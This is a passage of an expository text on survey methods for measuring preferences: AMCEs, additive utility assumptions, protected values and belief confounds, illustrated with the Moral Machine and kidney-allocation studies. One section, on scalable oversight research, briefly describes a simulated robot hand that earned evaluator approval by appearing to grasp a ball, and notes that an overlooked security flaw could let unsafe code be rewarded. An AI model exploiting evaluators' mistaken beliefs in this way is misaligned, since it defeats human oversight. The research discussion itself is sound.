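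How often each level appears can also change the measured effects. If people care less about age when someone is breaking the law, a survey with more lawbreakers will show a smaller effect of age. The Moral Machine showed dilemmas without traffic signals more often than others, so the researchers reweighted the answers to keep this arbitrary choice from affecting the results. But equal weights are also a choice, since these situations are not all equally common on real roads.

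### Does a positive effect mean majority support?

Suppose 40 of every 100 residents work during the day and always choose the plan with evening appointments when only one plan has them. The other 60 slightly dislike evening appointments, perhaps because of the traffic, but this affects their choice only when the plans are otherwise identical. As before, the wait, the number of patients and whether there are evening appointments vary at random between plans.

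The 40 daytime workers choose a plan with evening appointments 75% of the time. They pick it whenever the rival has none, and half the time when the rival has them too. They choose a plan without evening appointments 25% of the time, so the effect for them is +50 points. For the other 60, evening appointments can matter only when both other features match, which happens in a quarter of the pairs. The effect for them is a quarter as large and in the opposite direction, or −12.5 points. The AMCE for the whole town is

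0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 12.5 = +12.5 points.

So the AMCE is clearly positive even though 60% of residents would rather not have evening appointments. If the survey had varied only the opening hours, the AMCE for the same residents would have been negative.

The political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik drew attention to this problem in a 2022 paper. They showed that when all combinations of features are equally likely, the AMCE works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The 40 daytime workers rank the four plans with evening appointments above the four without. The other 60 people rank each plan with evening appointments one place below the same plan without them. In a Borda count, the large difference in the minority's rankings outweighs the small difference in the majority's. Abramson and colleagues concluded that the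 AMCE reveals little about many of the questions political scientists use it to answer.

Defenders of the AMCE accept the mathematics but not the conclusion, because any average has this property. A drug can improve average health even if it makes most patients slightly worse, provided that it helps the rest a great deal. The defenders add that the AMCE is useful for studying elections, because it estimates how much a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote if the survey's respondents and candidates resemble the election's voters and candidates. Counting how many people prefer each feature can also mislead. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but hardly anyone would let this decide their vote. A huge majority would then favor right-handed candidates, but the AMCE would be close to zero, which is a better guide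 to the election.

Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that some researchers use conjoint surveys to learn what respondents prefer, while others use them to learn how a feature affects an option's chance of being selected. The right quantity to report depends on the purpose.

This distinction resolves much of the dispute. A council can use the AMCE to estimate how evening appointments would affect a plan's share of a public vote, if the survey's plans resemble those on the ballot. To learn what its residents value, it needs to see the 40 and the 60 separately. It could ask about pairs that differ only in opening hours to find the majority, and then ask what each side would give up to get its way. Even then, the survey would measure the strength of a preference only relative to the other features it includes, so the daytime workers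 may not care more about clinics than their neighbours do.

Researchers now routinely give this warning. For example, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* states that its AMCEs are not majority preferences and can have the opposite sign from them.

### A current example: how to regulate AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a much simpler design than the Moral Machine's. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the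 rules would be national or international.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the Moral Machine, because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time.

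An AMCE of 12 points does not by itself show that most people prefer safety. Evening appointments had about the same AMCE in the invented town, where most residents opposed them. With so few features, the data allow a more direct check. The survey never showed two identical proposals, so about one pair in seven, or some 18,000 choices, should differ only in aim.

Preferences also differed between countries, which the pooled result does not show. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, but in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms.

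Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average, so people who chose safety were not necessarily against rules that promote innovation. The choices were biased towards the first proposal, which people picked 55.8% of the time. The gap of almost 12 points between the first and second proposals is about as large as the effect of safety. This bias does not favour safety or innovation, because each appeared equally often in both positions.

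Lundgren and Tallberg also predicted how often people would choose each of the eight possible proposals by adding up the effects of its three features. This works only if the appeal of safety rules does not depend on, for example, who develops them. They tested each pair of features for such dependence and found none that was statistically significant. A more detailed model suggested that safety rules gain about two points of extra appeal when governments develop them, which is small compared with the effect of safety itself.

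## The assumption that people trade features off against one another

Lundgren and Tallberg predicted the appeal of each proposal by adding up the effects of its features. Researchers who estimate utilities usually do something similar and write the utility of a scenario as a weighted sum:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ.

Each x is the amount of one feature, and each w is that feature's weight. Suppose every patient treated adds 0.01 to the utility of a clinic plan and every week of waiting subtracts 0.25. Plan A treats 1,000 patients with a six-week wait, so its utility is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Plan B treats 900 patients with a two-week wait, so its utility is also 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Dividing one weight by the other gives an exchange rate. Here 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, so residents would accept one more week of waiting if the clinic could treat 25 more patients.

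The exchange rate means something only if residents really would accept such a trade, that is, if their choices are compensatory.

### When a sum is justified

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when a sum can represent someone's preferences over three or more features. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that tiny changes in a feature never cause sudden jumps in how good a scenario is. How a person trades some features against one another also cannot depend on the levels of the rest. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa call this last condition mutual preferential independence in their 1976 book on decisions with several objectives.

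Ordinary preferences can violate the condition. A resident without a car might accept two more weeks of waiting in return for evening appointments if the buses run in the evening, but not if they stop at six. How much extra waiting she would accept for evening appointments depends on the bus timetable, so no sum of separate values can describe her choices.

With only two features, independence isn't enough, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a further condition in 1964. Suppose a resident finds 800 patients with a two-week wait as good as 900 with a six-week wait, and 900 with a one-week wait as good as 1,000 with a two-week wait. In each case, 100 extra patients make up for a longer wait. If her values add up, 200 extra patients must make up for both increases together, so she must find Plan C (800 patients, one week) as good as Plan A (1,000 patients, six weeks).

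These theorems assume that people answer without error. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for noisy choices. Its central condition is that the effect of changing two features together on the probability of a choice can be worked out from the effects of changing each one alone. None of these results shows that every unit of a feature counts equally. The first 100 patients may matter more than the next 100, so a researcher who uses a single weight per patient is adding the assumption that they matter equally.

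Preferences can also depend on things outside the scenario. A resident who thinks that districts should take turns cannot say which of two districts should get the clinic without knowing where the last few clinics went. Flanigan and Si (2026) study priorities of this kind, such as not harming one group disproportionately, in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They show that some of these priorities cannot be detected from answers about single cases.

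### Weighing and absolute rules

Suppose a respondent is choosing whom a self-driving car should spare. If each life counts 1 and each child adds 3, one child counts as much as four adults. Someone who follows an absolute rule of "children first" instead saves the child no matter how many adults are on the other side. Such a rule is lexicographic, meaning that the person compares the options on the most important feature and considers the next one only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order.

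| One child against | Values compared | Share saving the child (Bradley–Terry) | Choice under "children first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 adult | 4 and 1 | 95% | Child |
| 3 adults | 4 and 3 | 73% | Child |
| 5 adults | 4 and 5 | 27% | Child |

A survey that stops at three adults can't distinguish weighing from the absolute rule, because both lead to the same choice when the child faces three adults and to different choices when the child faces five. The falling percentages don't show that everyone weighs. People who follow the absolute rule should save the child just as often against three adults as against one, but the share saving the child would still fall in a group where some people follow the rule and others weigh.

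Asking people to choose between one child and five adults only partly shows whether they trade features off, because someone who saves the child may be following a "children first" rule or may just give the child a large weight. The Moral Machine uses groups of up to five, so its data cannot distinguish that rule from counting a child as much as six adults. In any survey with a limited set of scenarios, large enough weights reproduce a lexicographic rule exactly. But those weights can give the wrong prediction for a choice outside the survey, such as one child against ten adults. Someone who counts a child as much as six adults would save the ten adults, while someone who always puts children first would save the child.

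### Testing the sum on 15 million decisions

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested how well sums of utilities describe the Moral Machine data. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their simplest sum gave each kind of character a fixed utility and correctly predicted 71.9% of the choices held back for testing. Adding penalties for groups crossing illegally, and for groups the car could save only by swerving, raised this to 75.6%. A neural network, which could combine the same information in any way, reached 76.8%. No model could do much better than about 80%, because people disagreed about the same dilemmas.

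The additive model lost only 1.2 points in accuracy, but its errors were concentrated in certain kinds of dilemma. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a preliminary version of the study, gives the example of a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, with a cat crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of users saved the woman, but the model predicted 41%, because its penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat.

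In the full study, Agrawal and colleagues dealt with such errors by adding principles to the model, such as saving humans over animals. The first six principles raised its accuracy to 76.0%. Three more rounds, which added finer distinctions and combinations of principles, raised it to 76.8%, the same as the network's. The principle "humans over animals" applies only when the other group contains animals. Adding it makes the value of a group depend on the alternative, so a scenario no longer has a single utility.

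To find the missing principles, the researchers compared the additive model with the network rather than with the raw answers, because the largest gaps between a model and raw answers are often noise. For example, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats in one dilemma, but only 11% to 26% made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas.

The team then confirmed three effects in new experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first, people choosing between a human and a dog saved a criminal 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. Another effect appeared when there was no crossing signal. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, people saved that person at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. If it was heading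 for a man or a large person, people treated them almost as if they were crossing illegally.

The remaining effect contradicts the sum most directly. People chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an identical adult added to each side. The two adults cancel out in a sum, so adding them should make no difference. It made little difference when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal. But when the child was crossing illegally, adding the adults made people less willing to save the child's side. The researchers attribute this to people excusing a child who breaks the law but not an adult who does so with the child. They had predicted a difference in four of the twelve comparisons, and found it in three of those and in one other.

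An ordinary survey would probably have missed this. The network did worse than the additive models on small samples, and in the preliminary version it overtook them only beyond about 100,000 decisions. A researcher who suspects a particular failure can look for it with much less data by adding the same thing to both sides, as in these experiments.

### Eight kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, could compare a sum of feature weights with a separate estimate for each scenario because they had only eight scenarios, each describing a patient. They first asked 100 people which attributes ought to affect who gets a kidney, and the most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They then gave each attribute two possible values: a patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic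 drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Another 289 people judged all 28 pairs of patients.

The researchers estimated Bradley–Terry scores in two ways, once with a free score for each patient and once from the three attributes. The ratio of two scores gives the odds that people choose one patient over the other. The logarithm of a score is a utility, so adding weights is the same as multiplying scores.

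| Patient | Direct score | Score from attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1 | 1 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

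(The published table seems to print the attribute-based scores beside the wrong patients, since they multiply correctly only in the order of the patients' ID numbers.)

The two methods rank the patients identically, and their predictions differ by less than four percentage points for every pair. The direct scores depart slightly from a sum. In them, cancer lowers the utility of an otherwise ideal patient by 1.4 and that of a young heavy drinker by 1.1, while the sum subtracts 1.2 in both cases.

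The group preferred the 70-year-old with no other problems to the 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer, by about two to one according to the direct scores, so it did not always put age first. But this doesn't prove that any individual weighed the attributes, because the group would split the same way if a third of the respondents always put age first and the rest always put drinking or cancer first. Single decision-makers can be this rigid. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared 289 people with AI language models and found that the models' choices closely resembled a lexicographic ordering.

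Freedman and colleagues used the scores in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Their algorithm was itself lexicographic. It first maximized the number of transplants, then used the scores, which were based on personal attributes, to choose among the solutions that achieved that number. They did not let the scores override the number of transplants because respondents had never compared different numbers of patients.

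Although the algorithm used the scores only to break ties, it matched the top-ranked kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. The effect fell mostly on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order changed very little, so breaking ties required only a ranking.

Cousins and colleagues modelled individual people's choices about which patient should get a kidney, with 15 participants in one study and 40 in another. Interviews in earlier research had shown that some people simplify the information before they choose. They may consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, or just count the features that favour each patient. The new model therefore learns how each person transforms each feature and then adds up the results. It predicted 90% of choices in both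 studies, while a model with ordinary weights predicted 90% in the first and 89% in the second.

Judging by the model, one participant cared much more about the difference between no dependents and one than between one and two, and cared about the years of life a transplant would add only if the patient had no dependents. That pattern breaks the independence condition, yet ordinary weights predicted this person's choices almost as well as the model did (76% against 78%). Even for simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to follow such rules, ordinary weights predicted 85% of choices correctly. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that people weigh features as the weights describe.

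### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people say they would refuse certain trades no matter what they were offered in return. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call these values protected and suggest that they express absolute rules about actions, such as "do not destroy species", rather than judgments about outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls them "sacred values" and has studied the moral outrage people feel when someone offers money for them.

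In a weighted sum, a protected value would need an infinite weight. Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that one person who puts an infinite value on a forest makes the group's average infinite, whatever everyone else thinks. Two people with opposite protected values would make any decision impossible. A pairwise survey hides the problem, because someone who would never cut down the forest still picks an option each time, and the group's model turns those picks into a large but finite weight.

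A common reply is that such refusals are not serious and give way when the stakes are extreme. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments testing this, 50 students considered actions such as felling an old-growth forest, and 57% of their answers were that the action was unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine benefits, as large as they liked, that would justify the action, but they gave up only about 10% of these protected values.

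A later experiment found a larger change. Among the actions that the researchers challenged, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34%. But most of the exceptions people thought of involved more of the same thing, such as sacrificing one species to save several. People named a different kind of benefit in only nine of the 51 cases where they had started with a protected value. Trading species for species doesn't give an exchange rate between species and money. In another experiment, the overall share of protected values barely changed, from 57% to 54%, partly because people became stricter about actions that the researchers had not challenged.

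People were more willing to give up a refusal when the harm was small or unlikely. One questionnaire asked about approving genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, wipe out a wild plant. Among answers that expressed a protected value, 43% still favoured approval if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in 10 million, but only 7.5% did if the chance of harm was one in ten. People may treat one in 10 million as zero. However, in another experiment the number of violations mattered as well as their probability, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute rule.

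Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". Their results support this better for small harms than for large benefits, and the reply is about large benefits. When people imagined benefits, they gave up some protected values but kept many others. Even someone who eventually accepts a trade may not be weighing one side against the other. For example, she may save one child over any number of adults up to 1,000, but save the adults if there are more. If she were using an exchange rate, she should save two children over 1,500 adults, but she may still save the adults because she thinks that more than 1,000 deaths is always too many.

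The form of the question also affects how firm a protected value looks. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin asked 74 students about opening a dam, which would save 20 species of fish but kill some other species downstream. When students had to state the largest loss they would accept, those with protected values accepted less than the others. When students answered yes or no to a series of losses (2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species), those with protected values accepted more. Bartels and Medin suggest that the series of questions implies that some trade is appropriate, and that people who care about fish then try to save as many as possible. A forced binary choice also implies this, so it may lead people to make trade-offs they would reject if asked directly.

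There is also evidence that many people do weigh moral values against one another. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) described a war in which bombing civilians would bring an earlier surrender and save a larger number of soldiers. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice in 21 scenarios with different numbers at stake. Many chose a compromise, which a forced choice between the two extremes would have hidden, and their judgments were consistent enough to have come from maximising a single measure of rightness. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose theory treats the ban on harming bystanders as non-negotiable, responded that his theory does allow compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that it cannot explain compromises that are also consistent.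 The finding supports compensatory choice, but it doesn't show that people add the two values, since a measure of rightness can combine them in other ways.

### Options that nobody can rank

Some philosophers hold that certain values have no exchange rate between them. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. He also argues that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend, so the refusal need not be confused or stubborn.

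We can test whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a resident cannot choose between Plans A and B, and the town then finds a way for Plan A to treat five more patients. If the plans had been equally good, she should now prefer Plan A, so if she still cannot choose, they were not equal. Ruth Chang concludes that such options are still comparable and can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others, such as John Broome, think that "better" is merely vague in these cases, or that one plan is better and the resident can't tell which.

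A weighted sum cannot represent parity, but the error would be hard to detect in a survey. At a weight of 0.01 per patient, five more patients should move an even split to about 51%, and a researcher would need more than 10,000 answers to detect the difference reliably. Fifty more patients should move it to 62%. If the split stayed near 50% until the improvement became large, this would be evidence against the weighted sum. But it would not prove that the plans were on a par, because residents might be ignoring small differences, as Tversky suspected people do.

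## What respondents believe about the outcomes described

In a weighted sum, each x is usually the amount of a feature that the researcher wrote into the scenario. But respondents choose between the outcomes they imagine, which may differ from the ones described. Suppose a visitor to the Moral Machine saves a doctor and lets another adult die. She may think doctors deserve more protection, or she may simply want as many people as possible to live and expect this doctor to save patients.

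A believed feature is a property that a respondent takes a scenario to have, whether or not the description states it. If b is the amount of each feature that she believes is present, her utility is

u = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + ... + wₙbₙ.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between saving a doctor and saving another adult, and the only difference they see is the number of lives the doctor will save in future. Ana gives each future life a weight of 2 and expects the doctor to save one. Ben gives each future life a weight of 1 and expects the doctor to save two. Both reach a utility of 2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each of them will save the doctor 88% of the time, and repeating the question won't reveal the difference between them. If they are instead told that the doctor will save exactly one more person, and both believe it, Ana's utility is still 2 but Ben's falls to 1, and the model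 predicts that he will save the doctor 73% of the time.

### Recovering the weights when beliefs are known

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study this problem for people who judge the behaviour of AI systems. They mention an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. A researcher who knows that they believed this can conclude that they value grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

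In the model, each outcome has two lists of numbers, which give how strongly each feature is really present and how strongly the person believes it is present. The person's judgment is a weighted sum of the believed strengths, and the outcome's real value to the person is the sum of the true strengths using the same weights. The researcher has to know the features, both lists and the judgments. She then looks for weights that reproduce the judgments and uses them to calculate the real values.

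One of the paper's examples is a child, Alice, who judges four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply a weight of 2 for a non-linear plot and −1 for moral lessons. The other two stories then give 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking.

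This calculation assumes that Alice can assign a number to each story. If she only chooses between them, the researcher learns the differences in value but not the values. The weights −3, 1, 0 and 1 (in the order of the columns) would make every story worth one more than the original weights do, so they predict the same choices. Yet according to these weights, Alice likes moral lessons. A fifth story with a moral lesson and nothing else would distinguish the two sets of weights. The original weights predict that she will choose story 3 over it 73% of the time, and the alternative weights predict 50%.

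Lang and Forré prove that choices can be nearly as informative as numbers under certain conditions. The main condition is that the strengths of all the features add up to the same total for every outcome. When the conditions hold, the only extra ambiguity is the arbitrary zero point of the scale. Alice's stories don't meet the main condition, because the total is 2 for three of them and 5 for the fourth.

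Even with numerical judgments, a feature's weight remains ambiguous if the person never believes that the feature is present. In another example, an evaluator judges four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. Her belief about the flaw is zero every time, so any weight on it fits her judgments, including a positive one that would reward unsafe code. Adding one piece of code in which she notices the flaw resolves the ambiguity, provided that the researcher knows she overlooked it in the other piece. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of her beliefs about the outcomes she judged.

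The same method would separate Ana from Ben, but only if the researcher knows how many future lives each of them expects. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list all the features she cares about. They show that a richer model of her beliefs can replace the true one if it can express everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, perhaps one instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this idea speculative and do not test it.

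### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A more general result in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) suggests that a researcher could not work out both the beliefs and the values from behaviour alone, however much of it they observed. The paper divides a person into a set of values and a "planner", which is whatever turns those values into actions, including all the person's errors and biases. For any values and any behaviour, some planner turns those values into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the values and always produce the observed behaviour.

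Armstrong and Mindermann find that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out such a planner, even though it seems contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Someone who wants to save lives and chooses well behaves exactly like someone who wants people to die and always chooses badly. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few extra lines of code, so the two explanations are about equally simple. An explanation in which the person values nothing and follows a fixed rule is among the simplest of all.

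The paper also argues, less formally, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, an earlier experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

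More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person does. The observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they make mistakes, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The random utility model makes one such assumption, that people tend to choose the option they value more. If 73% of residents choose Plan A, its utility could be 1 higher than Plan B's, or 1 lower if residents tend to choose the plan they like less. Dismissing the second explanation is reasonable, but the choices alone don't rule it out.

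False beliefs and ordinary biases are a more practical worry than people who always choose badly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that when people may have such beliefs and biases, a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences. But their algorithm, which allows for false beliefs and strong temptations, produced the same kinds of conclusions about people's preferences as human judges did.

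Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that with suitable assumptions an observer can recover someone's goals even when her beliefs are wrong. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two unfinished routes. She prefers the one that leads to the left edge of the grid, because she wrongly believes the robot will then reappear on the right, near the treasure. An observer who assumes she knows how the grid works will conclude that she values the left edge for its own sake.

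Their model instead scores each route by the rewards along the way plus the future reward she expects from where it ends. Two routes that end in the same place have the same expected future, so her choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. Her goals can therefore be separated from her expectations. This requires that she values complete futures by adding up rewards, and that she prefers one unfinished route to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. The second requirement excludes people who systematically choose what they like less, so the result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's.

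### How one detail changes other beliefs

Researchers can also try to control what respondents believe. Setting the features at random, as conjoint surveys do, makes them uncorrelated only in the descriptions. Residents who read that a clinic has a short wait can still infer, for example, that few patients go there because it is bad.

Researchers need two versions of a description to lead to the same beliefs about everything relevant except the feature under study. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) calls this condition information equivalence. The paper's review of scenario-based survey experiments found that only 14% contained any sign that the researchers were aware of the issue.

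In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support using force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers also asked what respondents believed about ten other features of the country, such as its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. To avoid measuring beliefs about the effects of democracy itself, they asked what these features had been like ten years earlier.

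In the basic version, all ten beliefs differed significantly between the two groups. Respondents who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. These inferences are sensible, because real democracies more often have these features. However, they mean that the basic version cannot show whether people were reluctant to attack a democracy or reluctant to attack an ally. Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country made little difference.

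### What the remedies cost

Another version of the experiment also specified the country's military strength, trade and alliances. This reduced the differences in beliefs about trade and alliances, and about closely related features such as joint military exercises, but rarely eliminated them. Large differences remained in beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil.

Longer descriptions may also tire respondents, and adding details can produce combinations that are hard to believe. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials. An extra detail can also strengthen what respondents infer from the other details. If the description places the country in the Middle East, respondents can infer more about its religion from the word "democracy", because the link between the two is stronger there than in the world as a whole.

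Their replication of a study on welfare applicants shows how hard it is to anticipate every belief that a description might affect. The original study varied the applicant's name (such as Emily or Latoya) and stated how good a worker she was, in order to distinguish racial hostility from assumptions about work ethic. In the replication, stating worker quality reduced most of the differences in respondents' beliefs about the applicants. But the name still affected whether respondents thought she had grown up poor and whether they thought she would soon have another child. A remaining preference for Emily could therefore reflect these beliefs as well as hostility.

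A researcher could ask Ana and Ben how many lives they expect the doctor to save, and divide the utility of 2 by each answer. But this takes up survey time and works only for beliefs that the researcher thinks to ask about. Errors in the answers also carry over into the weights. If Ben carelessly says "one", his weight will come out as 2 instead of 1. He might also adjust his answer to justify the choice he has just made. Dafoe and colleagues randomised the order of their questions and found no relevant effect of order, which somewhat eases this concern.

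Comparing the choices of people who hold different beliefs is also risky. Those who expect more from doctors may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust authority, and those differences could affect their choices. Asking about beliefs is therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for correcting it.

**Varying the information.** The researcher can give different numbers in different versions of the scenario and see how the choices change. The model predicts the following for Ana and Ben:

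| Future lives the doctor will save | Ana saves the doctor | Ben saves the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% |

The last three rows show the weights. Ben's result when the number is not stated matches his result for two lives, so he must have been expecting two. The row for zero future lives shows whether people also value doctors for their own sake. If Ben did, he would save the doctor more than half the time in that row.

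Four versions need roughly four times as many answers. Respondents also have to believe the numbers, and mentioning future lives may lead them to consider something they would otherwise have ignored. If a doctor will never save anyone else, the scenario has to explain why, for example by saying the doctor is retired. But retirement makes the doctor seem older, and Moral Machine users preferred to save the young.

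Dafoe and colleagues found that adding details was less effective than using a story in which chance determines the feature under study. In their story, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the country remains a democracy, while in the other the president dies and the army takes over. Since luck decides the outcome, respondents should infer little from it about the country's wealth or religion. Differences in most of the beliefs were much smaller than in the surveys that didn't use this story.

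In all three versions, people were less willing to attack a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger in the story about the shooting. The additional beliefs therefore don't seem to explain the original finding.

However, such a story only applies to countries where a president's assassination could end democracy. Respondents may also feel sympathy for a president who has survived an attack. The researchers checked this with a story in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and got a similar result. Attributing an outcome to chance does not always stop respondents from making other inferences. In a study about subsidised childcare, the researchers told employees that they had won or lost a lottery for a place. This reduced but did not eliminate the differences in what employees believed about the firm, possibly because winners assumed there were many places and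 losers assumed there were few.

A lottery could also help in the doctor example. Suppose two equally good students apply to medical school, and a random draw gives one of them the only place. Respondents then have no reason to think that the doctor is cleverer or harder-working than the other person. But Ana would still expect the doctor to save one life and Ben would still expect two, because saving patients is a consequence of becoming a doctor. To separate these beliefs from their values, the researcher still has to state how many lives the doctor will save or ask respondents how many they expect.

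## How forced and hypothetical questions affect the answers

A researcher who knows exactly what respondents believe about each outcome still has to choose a form of question, and that form can change the answers. A forced binary choice makes people take a side when they might rather not, and a hypothetical question lets them take one without facing any consequences.

### Adding a third option

Users of the Moral Machine could not ask that a car ignore people's sex, age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this restriction made users appear to want lives treated unequally. Their main study asked roughly representative samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons about one feature at a time. One randomly chosen group had to say, for example, whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The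 other group could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

When forced to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% of people saved the women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. People were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups should have held similar views. At least 85% of people would therefore save women if they had to choose, but would ask for equal treatment if they could. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would give a utility gap of about 2 between saving a woman and saving a man, as large as the gap between Plans A and C in the clinic example.

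One defence of forced choices assumes that indifferent people pick at random. Here, nearly everyone who wanted equal treatment must have made the same choice, perhaps because of a convention such as "women and children first". They may also have had a slight preference for women, which a forced question is meant to detect. But we cannot tell from the percentages whether a preference is slight or strong, because they also depend on random variation in the answers.

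Bigman and Gray ran two further studies with American online participants. The equal-treatment option had not mentioned killing, so they gave 843 people a new version in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose equal treatment for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare the law-abiding.

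In the last study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most people (89.9%) chose the first car. However, someone who wanted to give priority to children but not to rich people had no such option, and may have rejected the second car because of status alone.

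In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) objected that the first two answers in the main study contained the word "kill" and the third did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third answer's policy. They pointed out that the more neutral wording in the second study had lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

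They also argued that Moral Machine users could ignore a feature. Each dilemma involved at least two features, so a user who thought age irrelevant could decide by something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions of users had done this, the measured effect of age would have disappeared. This may also explain why the preference for women was weak in the Moral Machine but reached 88% in Bigman and Gray's forced question, where sex was the only feature people could use to decide.

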